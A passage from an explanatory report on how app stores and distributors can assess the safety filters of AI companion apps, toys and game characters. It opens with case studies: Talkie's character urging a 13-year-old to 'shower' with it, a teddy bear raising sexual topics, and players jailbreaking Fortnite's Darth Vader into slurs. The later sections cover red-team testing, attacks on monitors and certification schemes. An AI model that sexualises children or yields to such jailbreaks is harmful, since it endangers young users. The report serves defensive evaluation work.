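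| Talkie's own minimum for signing up | 14 or 16, depending on the country |

Google Play most likely rated Talkie 18+ in some countries and Teen in the United States, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the two ratings. Google relies on IARC ratings, which vary by region, and Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found the Teen rating on the American listing ten days after Apple removed the app.

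eSafety's *Talkie*, a guide for families, gives the app's own minimum age as 16, while Apple's store listed the app for adults. A 16-year-old Australian could therefore meet the app's age rule and still be too young for its store rating. The mismatch also makes it unclear which audience the developer had in mind when it set any filter. A reviewer could have found the conflict by comparing the two published ages, without sending the app any messages.

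The store listing for Subsup's *Talkie Lab* was little help in judging the app's guardrails. In March 2026, the listing described a "creative playground" for trying out AI models and did not mention safety. By June, Subsup had added that the app included "content moderation and safety controls", without naming any type of harm or giving any test result. Neither version mentioned companions, although the listing for the original app, *Talkie*, had invited users to craft their "ideal companion".

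Apple's rule of 16 November requires an 18+ rating for apps with romantic or sexual virtual companions. Talkie Lab already had that rating, which was right for its content but did not keep children out, so the rule would have changed nothing here.

### How fast the stores reacted to Talkie

The best evidence for when Apple removed Talkie comes from the tracking service CompanionHunt, which Faisal cites. Between 17 and 18 November, the app disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that carried it. Reuters probably placed the removal in the week of 25 November because the journalists published their investigation that day. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) dates the removal to "Wednesday", which could be either the 18th or the 25th.

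凤凰网 reports that Apple removed the app the day after the journalists gave it their evidence. Apple confirmed that it had acted because of sexual content. Months earlier, the Australian newspaper report had included a mother's account of a character that encouraged her 13-year-old daughter to "shower" with it and suggested that she upload pictures of herself.

Apple had also removed Talkie once before. *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* (Chen, 2024) reported that the app had been missing from the American store for about six days and that its developer blamed "technical reasons". According to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), Apple removed it because of objectionable user-generated content, and MiniMax released a new version in 2025. Apple therefore already knew that MiniMax had struggled with moderation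 when it accepted the new version.

Google had not removed Talkie from Google Play by 28 November. People had downloaded it there more than 50 million times, and it also remained available on the web. Copies already installed on iPhones kept working, as they had in 2024.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens on 7 October 2026. It concluded that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it was safe for younger users.

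According to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI intended. But its support for teenagers in crisis did not work properly, and neither did the alerts meant to tell parents when a child may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The chatbot also talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person, although OpenAI had promised it would not suggest it had feelings for them.

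An output filter is well suited to the first of these tasks because a sexual reply is usually recognisable from the text. To send an alert, the system has to detect a warning sign in what the teenager writes, classify it as serious and message the right parent. A fault at any step leaves the parent uninformed, even if every reply is acceptable. Friendly language is difficult to filter because it can build up gradually, like the drift that Ramnauth and colleagues describe.

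OpenAI disputed the findings. After reviewing the method, it said that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the timing could explain the missing alerts. It is a weaker explanation for the friendly language, unless the protection against that also depended on the parental controls. If the controls take a while to start working, parents need to know, because they may assume that their child is protected as soon as they finish the setup.

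The published account gives neither the number of conversations nor a failure rate for the alerts. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which gives readers a reason to check its judgements, though in this case the group criticised its funder. OpenAI supplies the model, the guardrails and the product, so it could fix any fault without a separate studio having to pass the complaint along, but it denied that the test had found one.

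### A teddy bear in long conversations

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear that FoloToy sold with an OpenAI model inside. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. The testers brought up sex first, but the bear then raised further sexual topics by itself.

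The toys' guardrails held up better in short exchanges than in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Some of this difference would appear even if the guardrails never weakened, because longer conversations contain more replies. Suppose a toy gives two replies a minute, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unacceptable. The chance of at least one bad reply is about 2 per cent in ten minutes and 11 per cent in an hour. To show that the guardrails weaken, a tester has to find that replies late in a conversation are worse than early ones. The distinction hardly matters to a parent, because a child who talks to a toy for an hour is more likely to hear a bad reply in either case.

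The testers were adults who deliberately raised unsuitable subjects, so the results don't show how often a child would hear such answers. But the testers needed persistence more than technical skill, and a curious child can be persistent too. A small child is also unlikely to recognise a bad answer and report it, and a spoken answer leaves nothing on a screen for a parent to find.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew its products for a safety review and resumed sales about a week later. A week is enough time to change the bear's instructions or add a filter, but it leaves little time to run enough hour-long test conversations to measure a low failure rate. Suspension by OpenAI, the supplier, was a stronger measure than suspension by a shop would have been, because it could affect bears already in people's homes.

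Haivivi, a company in Shenzhen, sells BubblePal, a device that clips onto a stuffed animal and lets a child talk to it. 凤凰网 reports that BubblePal is for children as young as three and uses some technology from MiniMax, the company behind Talkie. This doesn't show that BubblePal has Talkie's faults, because Haivivi may use different instructions and filters. A retailer would have to ask which parts the two products share. That question may soon not matter in New York, where the state approved a five-year moratorium on AI chatbots in children's toys in November 2026.

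### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite in May 2025. A Google model generated his lines, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in a recreation of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Soon after the launch, players got him to repeat swear words and a slur, and recordings spread online. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the incident.

This is the clearest adversarial failure of the four, because players were trying to make a famous character say something he shouldn't. But the attack was simple. The forbidden words were ordinary, so checking the text against a word list before the software spoke it could have caught them.

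Epic could act in half an hour because it ran the game and had learned exactly what had gone wrong. It did not have to remove Fortnite from any store or wait for another company to submit an update. The quick fix is evidence of good monitoring and control, but it is little evidence of how well the filter handled other attacks afterwards. A company can block some words in half an hour, but it needs far longer to retrain a filter and test it thoroughly.

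### What the users were trying to do

The following table compares the four cases.

| Product | Apparent point of failure | Was the user trying to defeat the guardrails? | Who drew attention to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Age check and character instructions; the filter's role is unknown | Mostly not; one girl openly asked for insults | Parents, then journalists | Apple removed it about a day after receiving the evidence; Google still offered it ten days later |
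| ChatGPT for Teens | Alerts, crisis support and limits on friendly language | Testers were checking promised features | A watchdog group | OpenAI disputed the test |
| Kumma | Guardrails in long conversations | Testers raised forbidden subjects and kept going | A consumer group | OpenAI suspended the maker, which paused sales for about a week |
| Fortnite's Darth Vader | Check on spoken words | Yes | Players | Epic released a fix within 30 minutes |

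In all of these cases, the public first heard of the problem from someone other than a store or filter supplier. Stores and suppliers may also find failures themselves, but a fault that a store catches during review rarely makes the news. Failures also get more publicity when they involve well-known products, children or recordings that are easy to share. Successful attackers seldom report themselves, so these cases are not enough to establish whether ordinary failures are more common than successful attacks.

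Journalists' reports of these failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If each of Talkie's 11 million monthly users had one conversation a day, the app would handle about 330 million conversations a month. A failure rate of one in a million would then produce 330 bad conversations a month, and a rate of one in a thousand would produce 330,000. Journalists looking for affected families could find some at either rate.

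The cases show that a children's product needs more than resistance to jailbreaks. A filter could stop every attack in FAR.AI's collection and still let a character tell a lonely 12-year-old that she belongs to him, if the written policy doesn't forbid it or the system misclassifies her as an adult. The warlord's studio would miss that kind of failure if it tested only with skilled attackers. It would also need testers who talk to the warlord for an hour at a time, as a bored or unhappy child might, without trying to break anything.

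## How a distributor can assess guardrails it did not build

The studio that made the warlord character can test its game with skilled attackers and with people who just talk to him for an hour. The storefront can check only as much as the studio allows, so it must first decide what access to request.

### What each level of access can show

A reviewer who plays the game as a customer sees only the warlord's replies. A sexual reply would prove that the guardrails can fail, but a session without one proves much less, because the reviewer can't tell whether the filter blocked something, whether the model avoided the subject by itself, or whether the filter was running at all. In the Steam example, 0.07 per cent of the model's replies are sexual, and the filter misses 10 per cent of those. At these rates, the model would write about 21 sexual replies in 3,000 conversations of ten replies each,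 and reviewers would see about 2 of them.

With a test account that displays the filter's decisions, the reviewers would see all 21. They could then estimate the miss rate at about 10 per cent, though with so few cases the 95 per cent upper limit would be about 27 per cent. They would get a more precise estimate by sending the filter several hundred violating replies they had prepared. However, a test account's settings may differ from those that players get. If the studio set a stricter threshold on that account, even by mistake, the reviewers would be testing a different filter from the one players use.

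With access to live settings and logs, the storefront can check the filter's threshold, the model and filter versions, and how many replies went out unchecked because the filter timed out. It can also sample the replies that real players received. But logs contain nothing about attacks that nobody has tried yet, and they hold private conversations, which limits who may read them.

Some evaluators of AI models now get more access than a test account provides. OpenAI let SecureBio compare versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on, whereas FAR.AI had no such access to the four models it tested. AISI has also attacked the monitors that AI companies run internally, and it published early lessons in July.

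A storefront can do something similar with little effort by asking for a second build of the game with the filter switched off. If testers can get sexual content from that build within minutes, the game depends almost entirely on its filter to block it, and a filter outage would leave players unprotected. But more access doesn't make up for badly chosen attacks. In November, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of a monitor misleading.

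### What existing schemes certify

The storefront could also base its assessment on *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a good outline that AISI published in February 2025 for developers of advanced models. Under it, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, who might attack them and what it assumes. It then lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI recommends that third parties gather or check the evidence.

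Specifying the attacker is especially useful for a game, because a filter that withstands a bored teenager trying for an evening may not withstand an expert trying for a week. The process does not certify a system as safe. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute did not intend even its own evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades AI systems. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of its jailbreak test. Testers send a system 1,200 hazardous requests in 12 categories, rewrite the requests using publicly known attacks, send them again, and compare the shares of acceptable replies. The rewriting doesn't depend on what the system blocked, so the test doesn't simulate an attacker who adapts to the system's defenses. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*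 reports the results: 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, and none got a grade above "Good".

A storefront would struggle to turn these grades into a failure rate. A system graded "Good" produces between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as a reference system, or 7.7 to 23.1 per cent on the published scale. The automated judge also made frequent errors on labelled examples, passing 17.1 per cent of violating replies and wrongly flagging 29.7 per cent of acceptable ones. If it had raised false alarms that often in the main test, no system could have reached "Good" under attack. The published grades imply that at least two did, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often there.

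Goel and colleagues say the grades are not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They planned a full version of the test for early 2026, but MLCommons still listed it as a draft in June. A method that MLCommons (2026) published in February covers single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) found that success rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same model can differ by as much as 55 percentage points, and that either rate can be the higher one. A single-turn grade is therefore a poor guide to the guardrails in a game where players talk to one character for an hour.

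AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to what a storefront needs because it covers a particular product, not just a model or a company. *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, says that accredited auditors check the developer's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the auditors, says that auditors review live code, settings and logs, and that each agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

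AIUC-1 requires outside tests at least every three months for harmful replies, replies outside the product's purpose, and other risks the developer lists. The studio could add the storefront's rule on gore to that list. The standard also calls for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and can adapt their attacks, but its requirements set no maximum failure rate. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate is valid for 12 months.

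In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the AIUC-1 standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which product to certify and how much of it. The developer also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, tests the products, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that AIUC helps developers close gaps before it certifies them. This help may improve the product, but it makes AIUC a less independent judge of it.

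AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if the agents it insures failed. That gives it a good reason to be strict about failures that lead to insurance claims, but a sexual reply to a teenager might never lead to one. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers how a company manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal reviews. An auditor could find all of these in order at a studio even if its warlord character uses slurs. Good management still matters, because a well-run studio is more likely to notice that its filter has stopped working. *On AI Security* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, also recommends good assurance processes but warns that "we still don't get a security meter for AI".

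A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 lasts three years, with an audit in each of the first two years, according to the training site StartISO's *Maintaining Compliance*. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires them to keep the authority to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope. The certifier's contract is with the studio, so a storefront that wants to be told of a suspension should require notice in its own contract with the studio.

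| Scheme | Who tests | What they test | Can attackers adapt? | What a pass means | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's principles | The developer, ideally with third parties | Safeguards, against the developer's stated requirements | Yes, if the developer commissions red-teaming | There is no pass or seal | The developer plans its own reassessments |
| AILuminate jailbreak test (draft) | MLCommons | Replies to hazardous requests, with and without known attacks | No | A grade relative to a reference system | No fixed date; users should retest after updates |
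| AIUC-1 | Accredited auditors and AIUC | One product's controls and behaviour | Yes | The product meets the standard | After 12 months, with tests at least every 3 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certifier | The company's management of AI | The audit involves no attacks | The management system meets the standard | After 3 years, with audits in between |

A studio can reuse much of its paperwork between schemes. Goel and colleagues list the records an auditor needs, including version numbers, a log of every test prompt and reply, and results for each kind of harm. They say the same records would work for both AIUC-1 and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore.

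### Assessing the warlord's game

Suppose the storefront wants to sell the game to players aged 13 and over. None of these certificates would show how often the warlord breaks the game's rules, so the storefront commissions its own assessment. Before testing, it agrees with the studio on a written policy that defines severity levels and sets a maximum failure rate for each. Setting the limits afterwards would tempt them to choose ones the game had already met.

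The studio then supplies an evidence file. As AIUC recommends, the file lists the exact versions of the model and filter, the instructions, the thresholds, known failures and the results of earlier tests. It also covers what happens when the filter blocks a reply or times out. The reviewers compare the file with the running game, for example by sending the filter a text that should just exceed the stated threshold. The file can include a certificate for the model or the filter, but as AIUC acknowledges, a certificate doesn't show that this product is set up properly.

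Next, the storefront needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, which don't exist before release. The studio could invite people to a trial, but they may not talk to the warlord as paying players would. A limited release to adults would produce more realistic conversations. If it reached 1 per cent of the expected audience, players would have about 20,000 conversations in a month, and the reviewers could draw 3,000 of them at random. They should take no more than one from each player, because one person's conversations are likely to be similar. They also need a separate sample of hour-long conversations, which would be rare in the main one. Since adults may raise different subjects from 13-year-olds, the storefront should sample again once younger players join.

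People who work for neither the studio nor the filter's supplier read the conversations. A second person rereads a fifth of them, and the readers count disputed cases separately. The invented results below include only clear violations.

| Severity | Examples | Maximum share of conversations | Violating conversations among 3,000 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Mild swearing, admitting to being a program | 5% | 90 | 3.6% |
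| Serious | Gore, slurs | 0.5% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Critical | Sexual content, encouraging self-harm | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

The game meets all three limits, the last one only narrowly. A single sexual reply would have raised the upper limit for critical violations to about 0.16 per cent, and the game would have failed. This is harsh on good products, because even a game with a true rate of 1 critical violation in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of what the storefront allows, would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing. If the storefront read 4,750 conversations instead of 3,000, it could allow one critical violation without weakening its limit, and such a game's chance of failing would fall to about 8 per cent.

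The storefront also has to count every attempt. If a studio could take the 3,000-conversation test ten times and submit only the best result, a game with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing by luck, instead of 5 per cent.

A red team then attacks the game for a fixed number of hours, say 40. The testers can see the filter's decisions and may change their approach after every block, so they should find weaknesses faster than most players would. Before this test, the storefront has them attack a build with a weakened filter, because most people are bad at finding successful attacks. If they can't break that build, their failure to break the real one is only weak evidence that its filter is reliable.

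The testers record how long each violation took to find, whether a colleague could repeat it from written notes, and whether the method worked on other forbidden requests. Unlike the 3,000 conversations, the 40 hours are not a random sample, so the storefront can't convert them into a failure rate, but it can compare them with how long players are likely to keep trying. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which makes a similar comparison for more dangerous requests.

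Before testing begins, the storefront also writes down how it will decide:

- If the game exceeds the limit for critical violations, the storefront holds it back until the studio has fixed the problem and repeated the tests.
- If the game meets every limit and the red team finds no repeatable way to get critical content, the storefront releases it as planned.
- If the game meets every limit but the red team does find such a method, the storefront releases it with limits.

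Suppose the testers find a repeatable way to get sexual content after 26 hours. The storefront requires the studio to suspend accounts that make repeated attempts, and schedules a retest once the studio has fixed the weakness. Until the retest, it keeps the game restricted to adults. An adult who spends 26 hours getting a sex scene is unlikely to be harmed by it, but a 13-year-old could copy the method from a video in a minute.

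### Changes that void the result

All these results apply to one version of the game. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, including a new model, new instructions, different guardrails and a new group of customers. It recommends repeating only the affected tests where possible. For the warlord's game, that might work as follows:

| Change | What the storefront can reuse | What it has to repeat |
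|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | The limits on violations | A check for wrongly blocked replies |
| Looser threshold | Stored scores, which show which blocked replies would now pass | The red team |
| New filter | Stored unfiltered replies, which the new filter can score | The red team |
| New model or instructions | The prepared texts for testing the filter | The conversation sample and the red team |
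| New language | The written policy | Everything else |

The storefront should not let the studio decide which changes are important. AIUC-1 gives a 10 per cent change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. A studio that applied this rule only to overall accuracy could miss a serious change. In the earlier example of three thresholds, moving from the original setting to the looser one raised missed violations from 20 to 60 a month, but overall accuracy improved because the move also removed about 1,800 wrong blocks.

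A provider may also update its model without involving the studio. The studio can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and by negotiating advance notice of changes. The storefront can run a program that sends the game the same few hundred messages every day and checks for sudden differences in the replies. It should keep these messages secret so that nobody tunes the filter to them. MLCommons keeps 12,000 of its safety prompts private, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks when it published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

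Results can also go out of date when nothing in the game has changed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for systems already in use. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for an independent audit at least once a year, and again after significant changes. A year is too long for a popular game, because players can share a new jailbreak within hours. AIUC-1's three-month interval suits red-team testing better, with an extra test whenever a working jailbreak appears online.

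### Monitoring and withdrawal

The storefront can learn a good deal about the filter from daily counts of blocks and timeouts, which the studio can report without sharing any conversation text. At the original threshold in the earlier example, the filter stops about 2,180 conversations a month, or 73 a day. A day with no blocks would almost certainly mean that the filter had stopped running. A sudden rise could mean that players were sharing an attack or that an update had made the filter stricter.

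These counts don't include violations that the filter misses, so somebody still has to read a sample of conversations. If readers checked 300 a month and found no critical violations, after ten months they would have a sample of 3,000 and an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the rate of critical violations. But they can combine the months only if the model, filter and settings stayed the same. If the provider updates the model every three months, the sample can't exceed 900 and the limit can't fall below about 0.33 per cent.

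Players should know that someone may read their conversations, particularly in a game where they might confide in a character. The studio can remove names and account details and have reviewers work on its own systems, so that the storefront receives only the results. Even this may be impossible in some products. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer settings under which they retain no data or allow nobody to inspect it. A studio that uses such settings could recruit players who agree to share their conversations, though these players may behave differently when they know someone will read what they write.

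Reports from players can reveal failures that a sample misses, so the storefront should receive a copy of each serious report. AIUC suggests recording near misses and, for each incident, how it was discovered, how long that took, which component failed and which safeguard limited the harm. If a sexual reply reached a player only because the filter timed out, the studio should change what happens after a timeout rather than retrain the filter.

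Removing a game from sale doesn't protect people who already own it, so the storefront's contract should require the studio to be able to switch off live dialogue in every installed copy and use scripted lines instead. The reviewers should test this switch before release to make sure it will work in an emergency. The contract can also set deadlines for responding to failures, such as one hour for a sexual reply to a child and a week for a warlord character who keeps discussing his own programming.

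### Ways to rely less on the filter

A distributor that can't establish how good a filter is may be able to rely on it less, for example by running a second filter of its own. In the earlier example, the studio's filter misses 20 of the 200 violating conversations each month. If the storefront's filter also missed 10 per cent, independently of the first, only 2 would get through. If it missed half of the conversations that got past the first filter, 10 would get through. Adding the second filter could also double the number of wrong blocks, from about 2,000 to 4,000.

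Most storefronts should not add a second filter. Unlike Roblox, a storefront such as Steam would have to reroute every reply through its own servers, which would add delay and give it access to millions of private conversations. It would also need to apply each game's rules, since a threat that suits a warlord character in one game could be unacceptable in a game for small children.

The studio could instead have players choose from a list of questions, so that they can't type a jailbreak. The main remaining risk is that the model produces a bad reply by itself, and the random sample covers this because every player has the same limited set of choices. However, players lose much of the freedom that makes live dialogue attractive. As a compromise, the studio could let players type only about subjects in the story, but it would then have to rely on another filter to recognise those subjects.

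Pre-approved lines offer more certainty. The studio could have writers produce 2,000 lines and limit the model to choosing among them. At ten seconds a line, a reviewer could read them all in less than six hours and certify that none contains sexual content. The model could still choose a harmless line in the wrong context. For example, a warlord character might say "Do it, if you have the courage" to a soldier, but the same line would be dangerous as a reply to a player who has just mentioned suicide. Alternatively, the studio could use approved lines only when the filter blocks a reply or fails to answer. This prevents unchecked replies during an outage, but doesn't help with violations that the filter misses.

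Age limits reduce the harm when a guardrail fails, but they don't make failures less common. They suit sexual content and gore, which many adults accept, but not encouragement of self-harm, which is dangerous at any age. They also work only as well as the age check, and Talkie's adult rating did not keep children out.

Pre-approved lines are the best of these options for a product aimed at young children, because a reviewer can examine everything a character can say, as raters once did with scripts. For the game with the warlord, a fallback to approved lines and an initial age limit would cost little and keep most of the appeal of live dialogue.

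### The cost to small studios

Reading 3,000 conversations takes about 100 hours, rereading a fifth of them takes another 20, and the red team works for 40. If readers cost $30 an hour and skilled testers $150, the assessment costs $9,600, or nearly $40,000 a year if the storefront repeats it every three months. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would make the assessment a minor expense for a large publisher and perhaps an unaffordable one for a two-person team. Requiring the same assessment for everyone could leave live dialogue to the biggest companies, whose filters aren't necessarily better.

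The storefront could set a looser standard for games with fewer players. A game with 20,000 conversations a month might need only 300 conversations without a failure, which take 10 hours to read. The upper limit on its failure rate would then be about 1 per cent, or 200 failures a month, compared with 0.1 per cent, or 2,000 failures a month, for the warlord's game. The smaller game could do less total harm, but each of its players might face ten times the risk, and the developer's lack of money gives parents no reason to accept that. The looser standard is reasonable for swearing in a game for adults, but not for sexual content in a game for children.

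Sharing the work would be fairer. The storefront could pay for one thorough test of a standard package, with a fixed model, filter and threshold, and let small studios use it without repeating that test. Each studio would still have to test its own character, because the character's instructions can change what the model writes. AIUC recommends combining shared assurance for suppliers with separate checks on each product, but warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Similarly, a weakness in the standard package would affect every game that used it.

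A small studio can also avoid most of the cost by using pre-approved lines. The dialogue will be less ambitious, but a two-person team may be better off with a character it can check than with one it has to monitor every day.

### What the storefront can certify

After this assessment, the storefront could publish a statement such as: "In March, independent readers checked 3,000 randomly chosen conversations between adult players and the warlord in version 1.4. They found no sexual content and no encouragement of self-harm. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations contained either. After 26 hours, testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found a repeatable way to get sexual content." Each sentence describes a test that someone carried out, and another assessor with the same access could check it.

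The storefront can't certify that no player will get past the filter, because its own testers did. Even if they had failed after 40 hours, someone else might have succeeded with more time. The storefront also can't assume the result holds for version 1.5, the German edition or younger players without further tests.

Shoppers could easily miss these limits if the storefront reduced the statement to a badge. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to explore a website that grades AI models on safety. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

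An average score can hide failures. In the same study, scores for the 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted only each model's worst result on each test item. A storefront should therefore publish separate results for each kind of harm and each language, alongside the version, test date and expiry date. If the game's page has room for only one line, parents would learn more from "Dialogue is written live by AI and may break the game's content rules" than from "Safety tested".
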